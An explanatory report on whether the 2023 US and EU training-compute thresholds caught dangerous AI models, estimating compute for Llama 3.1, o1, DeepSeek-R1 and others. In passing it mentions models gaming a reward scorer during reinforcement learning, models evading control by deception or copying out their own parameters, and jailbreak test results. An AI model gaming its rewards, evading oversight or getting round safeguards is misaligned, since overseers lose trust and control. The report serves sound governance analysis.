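# Whether the 2023 training-compute thresholds captured the dangerous AI models of 2024 to 2026

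## What the two thresholds were and how to tell whether they worked

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that singles out an AI model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The United States adopted the first one in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that set the threshold at 10^26 operations. That December, European Union negotiators agreed on a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The American order required developers of models above its threshold to report to the government, while the AI Act also requires developers of models above its own threshold to test them for serious risks and reduce those risks.

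Both thresholds were based on the assumption that larger models would continue to be more dangerous. This was reasonable in 2023, when developers got most of their new capability by training bigger models on more text. From late 2024, they found other ways to make models more capable. The only way to find out whether the thresholds still caught the dangerous models is to examine the models individually.

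### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Later stages adjust the same parameters for narrower purposes. Fine-tuning trains the model on selected examples. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs, which at first meant answers that people preferred. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the type that matters most after 2024, rewards correct final answers, so the model learns to work through a problem at length.

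A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in operations per second, is a separate quantity. An Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations at that speed, and longer in practice, because real training runs do not keep chips at their rated speed.

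Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The rule holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only that fraction goes into the formula.

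Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the US threshold.

Developers can also estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, with an error of up to 30%. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold, but it could easily move a model that sits close to one. Because many developers disclose none of the inputs, outsiders can only estimate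 which side of a threshold some models fall on. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), published by the research group Epoch AI, counted 81 models with known compute above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that level but lacked confirmed training details.

### What the American order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, was meant to regulate dangerous capabilities rather than size. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets; and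 evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to block such uses.

Nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will have those properties, so the order set a compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions that triggered the reporting duty and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

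Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the trained models' parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. These reporting provisions did not stop companies from training or releasing any model. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

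The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. The rule would require companies to notify the department quarterly and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, and estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying.

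President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The US threshold therefore had federal force for less than fifteen months, and for later models one can only ask whether the order would have captured them. The number survived in state laws, while a federal executive order of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarking to decide which systems qualify as covered frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary.

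### What the AI Act requires

In Europe, Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this standard to move as models improve and does not tie it to a fixed level of capability. The 10^25 threshold, however, stays the same until someone changes it.

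The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer estimates a model's total compute before starting a large pre-training run and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25. Otherwise, the developer must keep counting compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if later training pushes the total over the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Developers of open-source models have some exemptions below the threshold, but above it they must meet all of these requirements.

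A developer whose model crosses the threshold can contest the classification by showing, for example through benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the developer, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission does not consider arguments that safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission explains that it has this power because a model can pose a systemic risk without crossing the threshold. It can also amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

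The EU duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model released in 2024 could therefore exceed the EU threshold long before anyone could enforce the duties against its developer.

### Where the numbers stood in 2023

The two largest models in Rahman and colleagues' database in April 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Rahman and colleagues put the training compute of Falcon-180B, then the largest model with downloadable parameters, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a fifth of GPT-4's. That places GPT-4 near 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold was about half of GPT-4's compute and the US threshold was about five times it.

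When European negotiators chose 10^25, a few models were already above it, and more were sure to follow. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and the price of a given amount of computation was falling. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation cost about $7 million for a 10^25 model and $70 million for a 10^26 model, though they admit that their assumptions about chip rental are rather optimistic. Many companies can afford $7 million. The American threshold, by contrast, covered few models, if any, when Biden signed the order. Rahman and colleagues projected that the top models would pass it during 2024 if the trend held, but as late as September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register that it "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

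From this alone one would expect the EU line to err by catching too much and the US line by catching too little.

### Which operations count

Which other stages a rule counted hardly mattered when pre-training used nearly all of the training compute, but it matters a good deal once developers use substantial compute in later stages.

As a general principle, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly updates its parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers need not count the compute used to train a teacher model whose outputs they used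 for distillation, or to train auxiliary models such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The American order was vaguer and referred only to the quantity of computing power used to train a model. The Commerce Department's proposed rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But the proposed trigger was a "training run" above 10^26, and the definition left unclear whether a pre-training run and a later reinforcement-learning run on the same model counted as one run or two. The definition also did not mention synthetic data.

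| Computation spent on | EU guidelines (2025) | US proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts, though perhaps as a separate run |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, discards included | no provision |
| Training a teacher model | need not count | no provision |
| Training reward models | need not count | no provision |
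| Safety tests and other evaluations | need not count | no provision |
| Running the finished model for users | does not count | does not count |

The last row is important. Both rules count the computation used to train a model, but not the computation a user or developer uses to run the finished model, no matter how much it improves the answers. The European total includes computation from running a model only when the outputs become training data.

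Heim and Koessler recommended an even narrower count, covering only pre-training. They argued that the known statistical relation between compute and performance describes pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, with 14% the highest share they knew of outside one small robotics model. Re-measuring every fine-tuned version would also burden many developers for little benefit. These reasons were sensible at the time, but the same paper cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. If a stage that uses 1% of the compute can yield the benefit of a fivefold larger run, a count of operations will hardly reflect that gain, whether or not it includes that stage.

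### The argument of 2024

Heim and Koessler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made a detailed case for compute thresholds. They argued that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. All three correlations are loose, and they called compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Bigger models have done worse on some tasks, other abilities seem to appear suddenly, and how much harm a capability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

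Compute is a practical measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. It is also hard to manipulate. A developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark, but using less compute with the same methods generally makes the whole model worse. And because compute is expensive, a threshold set at the right level exempts small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should serve as an initial filter to select the models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of what those models can do should then determine most of the precautions. Pistillo and colleagues reached much the same view, and added that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

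Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed number to identify dangerous models, and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler conceded that compute was a crude proxy, but replied that she had neglected the thresholds' purpose as a filter, which can be crude if someone then examines the models it catches.

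That reply covers only one of the two errors a filter can make, which is catching a harmless large model that evaluators then clear. It doesn't cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold, which nobody evaluates. Heim and Koessler accepted that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and pointed to other laws for part of the problem. For the rest, they thought any weakening of the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual enough to give regulators time to adjust. They noted that the link could weaken if pre-training became less important to a model's final capabilities. OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model in September 2024 was an early test of their prediction that the change would be gradual.

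It is also unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the thresholds. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, which is a reason to lower them. But cheaper chips let more companies, including smaller ones, train models above the thresholds, and experience may show that models just above them are harmless. Both are reasons to raise them.

### How to judge a line

Judging whether the thresholds worked requires a measure of danger that does not depend on compute. Three kinds of evidence are available for the models of 2024 to 2026, and any one of them counts here as a sign of danger: the developer's classification of the model at a dangerous-capability level, a test result from a government institute, or a documented real-world incident.

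Developers' classifications are the most plentiful evidence and need the most care. Several large companies publish safety frameworks that define levels of capability in areas such as biology or hacking, and announce when a model reaches one. These companies know their models better than anyone, but they also write the definitions, run the tests and interpret the results. Some assign a level as a precaution because they cannot rule the capability out, and a company without a framework never classifies anything. A classification is therefore fair evidence that a model is dangerous, but an unclassified model may be dangerous too. Government institutes are more independent, though they test fewer models and often need the developer's cooperation. Incidents are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they happen long after a threshold should have flagged the model.

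Evidence that a model is dangerous still counts when the model has safeguards. Both the American definition and the Commission's guidelines focus on what the model can do, regardless of its safeguards. This is reasonable because users sometimes get around safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them.

A threshold is too early if developers cross it well before models trained with that much compute show any sign of danger. It takes a long run of harmless models above the threshold, not just one, to show this, and the remedy is to raise the threshold. A threshold is too late if models below it already show signs of danger, and the remedy is to lower it. A threshold selects the wrong models if a dangerous model falls below it while harmless models from the same period, trained with more compute, fall above it. Changing the number can't fix this, because a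 threshold low enough to catch the dangerous model would also catch all the harmless ones.

Misses should count against the thresholds more heavily than false alarms, because the whole defence of the thresholds is that they are filters. A false alarm in the United States would have meant little work for a developer, since the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours, spread over 15 companies, come to about 330 hours each per year. A false alarm in Europe means more work, because the developer must evaluate the model and guard it, but the developer can contest the classification. A missed model gets none of this scrutiny unless its developer volunteers it or some other rule applies. The EU can correct a miss by designating the model, if it notices in time. Under the American order, officials could not have designated a single model and could only have changed the technical conditions for everyone.

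## Inflection-2, Llama 3.1 405B and other models above the EU line that showed no special danger

Epoch AI, a research group, publicly lists the AI models it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the EU line. The list has 33 entries, the newest from about mid-2025. Another 22 models probably fall below the line, but the group could not confidently rule them out. The number of models above the line has almost certainly grown since. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months.

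The 33 models come from 12 developers. Most are well known for AI, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but one is the oil company Saudi Aramco. Several of the models look like false alarms, meaning they are above the line but have shown no known sign of danger.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Basis of Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | developer's announcement |
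| Metabrain | Saudi Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | model size and data, low precision |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | model size and data |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | model size and data |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | model size and data |
| Sora | OpenAI | no figure, probably above 10^25 | video quality and developer's hardware |
| Veo 2 and Veo 3 | Google DeepMind | no figure, probably above 10^25 | video quality and developer's hardware |

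The list may be missing some false alarms. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from the companies with the most hardware, but it found lesser-known developers mainly through leaderboards, where it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model it knew to be above the line. Epoch could easily have missed a developer that spent 10^25 FLOP on a mediocre model, which is the most likely kind of false alarm.

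### How close to the line they were

Inflection-2 is exactly on the line. The AI Act's presumption applies only to totals greater than 10^25, so whether it covers this model depends on how Inflection AI rounded its figure. Pangu Ultra and Metabrain are 10% above the line, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows in developers' estimates. Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B are far enough above the line that an error of that size would not put them below it.

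Inflection-2.5, the successor to Inflection-2, may have fallen just under the line. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Because it beats Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks, Epoch AI assumed that it took at least as much compute and lists it at 1.0 × 10^25. That assumption may be wrong, since better algorithms can produce a better model from less compute.

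The training compute of these models is easy to establish because somebody published a total or the inputs to one. For many other models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, the developer published too little, so Epoch AI estimated compute from scores on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For each benchmark, it used models whose compute it knew to fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute. Each benchmark then gives one estimate for a model of unknown compute, which is the compute at which the curve reaches that model's score. The final figure is the median of these estimates. Newer models get higher scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

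To check the method, the group left out one model with known compute at a time and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of 2.2 could put the true figure anywhere from 7.3 × 10^24, which is below the line, to 3.5 × 10^25. An error of 5.0 could put even GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, below the line. Of the models whose compute the group inferred only from benchmarks, only GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would stay above it.

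The method also overestimated training compute for five of the seven models in the published check, including the two just below the line. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and a Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 when the actual figure was 6.3 × 10^24. Seven models are a small sample, but the results suggest that some models listed slightly above the line belong slightly below it.

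None of this changes a model's legal status, because the developer knows how much compute it used. The European Commission wants each notification to give the compute to two significant figures and to describe how the developer estimated it. Checking that figure is harder, and a report in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and to verify training runs, including undeclared ones.

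Epoch AI did not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Part of such a model's score comes from the computation it uses while answering, and the method would wrongly attribute that part to training. Epoch still listed o1 and its successor o3 as probably above the line, without giving a figure, because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware for training on that scale. It judged that the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the line. From late 2024, outsiders therefore had no good way to estimate the training compute of the fastest-improving models unless the developer published it.

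### The evidence that they were harmless

A model's place on the list is evidence only of its training compute, so the evidence that these models were harmless has to come from elsewhere. That evidence is strongest for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported in 2024 that volunteers who used the model to plan cyberattacks, or chemical or biological attacks, did not do significantly better than with the internet alone. This tests the danger directly, though Meta was testing its own model. Meta also released the parameters, so other people can train the model further, and a test of the original can't rule out that a modified version would be dangerous.

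There is much less evidence about Inflection-2, Nemotron-4 340B, Metabrain and Pangu Ultra. They are counted here as probable false alarms because there is no known sign that they were dangerous, which is weaker than a finding that they were safe.

Sora and Veo generate video from text. They can produce convincing fake footage, which is a real harm, but they offer little to someone who wants working attack code or laboratory instructions, the kinds of danger that the American order listed. The EU line covers only general-purpose models, and Sora and Veo probably qualify, though this is not obvious. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as sharpening images, but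 it regards video generators as fairly flexible, even though its guidelines also say that no other type of output gives a model as wide a range of capabilities as language does.

The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models of its day. By that standard, Llama 3.1 405B may not have been a false alarm, since its estimated training compute matched that of GPT-4o, one of the leading models in July 2024. Pangu Ultra is a much clearer false alarm. When Huawei presented it in April 2025, xAI had already released Grok 3, which took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, roughly 40 times as much as Pangu Ultra. As time passed, the fixed threshold covered models further and further behind the most advanced ones.

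### What a false alarm costs

The duties to assess and reduce risks last for the model's whole life. The European Commission counts theft of the model's parameters and cases where the model copies its own parameters out as serious incidents, which a developer must report. Developers of open-source models lose three exemptions, so they must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can ask it to withdraw the model from the market.

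A company with several models doesn't have to repeat all of this work for each one. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model, so a new fine-tuned version doesn't count as a new model. Developers can also build some protections once and use them for all their models. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods and may get more requests for information.

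The act has probably required very little so far from the developers of the models in the table. All the models came out before August 2025, so the developers of any that were on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply. Even then, the European Commission will not require a developer to retrain an old model or make it unlearn something if that would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The duties also don't apply to a model that never reaches the EU market, and an oil company may have had no plans to sell its model there.

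A developer can contest its model's classification when it notifies the European Commission. If training has not finished, it can submit forecast benchmark results instead of actual ones. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's size, design, training data and expected tool use. It then considers how far the compute exceeds the line and anything else that affects capability, and decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer can read and respond to a draft decision.

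If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model on other grounds. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria as "qualitative and discretionary", which seems fair, because the standard depends on the best models at the time and a developer can't work out in advance what benchmark score would be low enough.

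Pangu Ultra seems to have a good case for contesting its classification, since its training compute was 10% over the line and a small fraction of that of the leading models. But no provider seems to have contested a classification, at least in public. This is only weak evidence that the process works badly or that nobody minds the duties. The Commission has been able to decide such cases only since August 2025, and it keeps the business information it receives confidential, so a challenge could pass unnoticed. Developers also have reasons not to bring one. Those with the best arguments tend to have older or smaller models, for which the duties are still distant, while those with the newest and largest models would have to argue that these are not among the most advanced.

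### Too early, or only a wide filter?

Models with no known sign of danger crossed the EU line from late 2023 until at least the spring of 2025. If the line is judged by whether it picked out dangerous models, the criticism that it triggered too early is partly right. The usual reply is that a filter should catch more than it needs to, because one that never caught a harmless model would almost certainly miss some dangerous ones. This reply is sound for the models of 2023 to 2025, because there were few false alarms, the developers had years to comply, and there was a procedure for seeking an exemption.

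It is less convincing once the number of models grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected this growth for the US line. The projection starts with the largest training run of each year, which depends on how much a developer invests in chips, how much computation a dollar of chips provides, and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. Epoch AI then assumed that each year's other notable models would be distributed below the largest one as they were from 2010 to 2024, and counted how many exceeded the line. It counted a base model and the versions trained from it as one model.

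| Forecast | Line | By | Models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median scenario | US, 10^26 | start of 2026 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | US, 10^26 | 2028 | 80 |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | US, 10^26 | 2030 | over 200 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | EU, 10^25 | end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |

The figures for 2030 range from 61 models if investment levels off to 528 if it booms. When Epoch AI tested the method on past data, its two-year predictions were off by about five models on average, a large error when the prediction is only ten. The forecast for the EU line comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

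The EU forecast looks plausible so far. Developers produced the 33 listed models in a little over two years after GPT-4, or about 15 a year. They would need to produce about 20 a year to reach 103 by the end of 2028, and nearly 80 a year to reach 306. The US forecast is harder to check because leading developers now publish fewer details of their training, as Epoch AI noted when it made the projection. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed only two models above 10^26, Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4, and it is unclear whether another eight arrived by the start of 2026.

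A threshold that captures many models helps only if officials can examine them. The people who drafted the code of practice's rules for the most advanced models assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them, and the 12 developers on the list fit that assumption. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. They could plausibly examine 33 models, many of them old, but could hardly give 300 the same care. As the count rises, the main harm from flagging a harmless model becomes the time that officials spend on it and could have spent on a dangerous one. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so as of April 2026.

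## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: capability from reinforcement learning

Most of the apparent false alarms above the EU line came from pre-training bigger models on more text. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Both models were better at mathematics, science and programming than their training compute would suggest, because their developers had added a stage of reinforcement learning to a model that could already write fluently. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described its training, so outsiders can estimate its compute with some confidence. By coincidence, President Trump revoked the American order on the day R1 came out.

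### How the training works

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that had been through pre-training only, and first used reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure, which repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. The training software picks 32 questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, programming, science or logic.
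2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, working through the problem before it gives a final answer.
3. A simple program scores each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. It also checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the right format, but it does not judge the reasoning.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts at each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

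An attempt counts as better or worse only in comparison with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a good base model, as Epoch AI explains in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, because a weak one would hardly ever produce a right answer to learn from.

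DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps, and R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (An earlier, widely repeated figure is a rise from about 10% to 71% over roughly 8,000 steps.) The model's answers became much longer, although the scoring program gave no reward for length. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, as the model more often went back over its work and tried another approach. DeepSeek gave it no examples of this during the reinforcement learning, though the web text used to train V3-Base probably contained many.

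R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on several thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples and finished with a shorter round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so the extra training improved its mathematical ability only a little.

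The method works best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to score the reasoning problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of solving the problem. This kind of training should therefore improve a model's hacking skills sooner than its biology skills, since a program can check whether attack code runs but not whether a laboratory protocol works. R1 provides little evidence about this, because software tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

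### What o1 gained over GPT-4o

OpenAI has published much less about o1. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o with o1-high, the setting at which o1 reasons longest. o1-high scored 77% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, up from 50%. They think the added training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

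The comparison depends on their guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and the 10% is also a guess. Part of the improvement came from computation at run time, because o1-high writes far more before it answers. According to *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, longer reasoning accounts for most of the gain in the first reasoning models. In his example, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model, and was only somewhat better when both wrote the same amount. But reinforcement learning enabled the model to use the extra length well, so the large gain still required the small addition to training.

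If o1 was built on GPT-4o, as guessed, its training compute was at most about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. Both figures are above the EU threshold and well below the US one, so the added reinforcement learning didn't move the model across either.

In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "low" for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. Medium was the second of four levels. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model that was still rated medium after safeguards, but not one still rated high. The company thought o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not rate it too dangerous to release. By OpenAI's own assessment, the US threshold did not miss a dangerous model when o1 fell below it.

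### How much compute R1 took

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the base model, V3, as a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Soon after the release, Epoch AI multiplied 8,000 steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts per question, an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, the number of active parameters, and 8 operations per parameter and token, which gave 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It used 8 operations instead of the usual 6 because V3's design needs unusually many to generate text. Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that they were the biggest uncertainty in the calculation.

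Those earlier estimates were much too high. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues report using 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, which is 1/128 as many attempts per step as the estimates assumed. All the training after V3-Base took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1, and 5,000 to create fine-tuning data. That is about 5.5% of the 2,664,000 H800 chip-hours used to pre-train V3, or about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips were equally busy.

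The chips were probably less busy than assumed, so the 1.8 × 10^23 operations calculated from chip-hours is better read as an upper estimate. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts. At 8 operations per parameter per token, its share of that total would imply nearly 80,000 tokens per attempt, but DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 for the rest.

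| | With Epoch AI's first estimate | With DeepSeek's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of V3-Base | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Later training | 6.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Total for R1 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Share of the EU line | 39% | 35% |
| Share of the US line | 3.9% | 3.5% |

R1 was well below both compute thresholds either way. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the added training cost about $294,000, on top of $5.3 million for pre-training V3. These figures exclude earlier experiments.

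Whether they leave out anything else is disputed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that the web pages in V3's pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add such material intentionally. Even if OpenAI's researchers were right, the Commission's guidelines would not require DeepSeek to count the compute that OpenAI had used to train those models.

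V3 was already below the EU threshold before reinforcement learning turned it into R1, because DeepSeek had made pre-training unusually efficient. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then made V3 into one of the best models available at reasoning. The Commission could lower the threshold every year or two if efficient pre-training were the only problem.

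A lower threshold still couldn't separate R1 from its base model, V3. R1's total training compute was only 5% to 19% higher than V3's, which is within the Commission's 30% margin of error. Any threshold low enough to cover R1 reliably would also cover V3 and many weaker, less efficiently trained models. Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as much compute as R1, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra about three times.

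### Dangerous, or only capable?

There is little doubt that R1 is capable. DeepSeek reported that it scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 75.7%. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek had quoted scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. Because companies tend to choose benchmarks that suit their own models, Epoch AI thought o1 was probably a little better overall.

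The evidence of danger is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's safety report does not assign R1 a dangerous-capability level, and mostly covers whether the model refuses questions, or answers them with care, when it should. Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harm to people, and ethics, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

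| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

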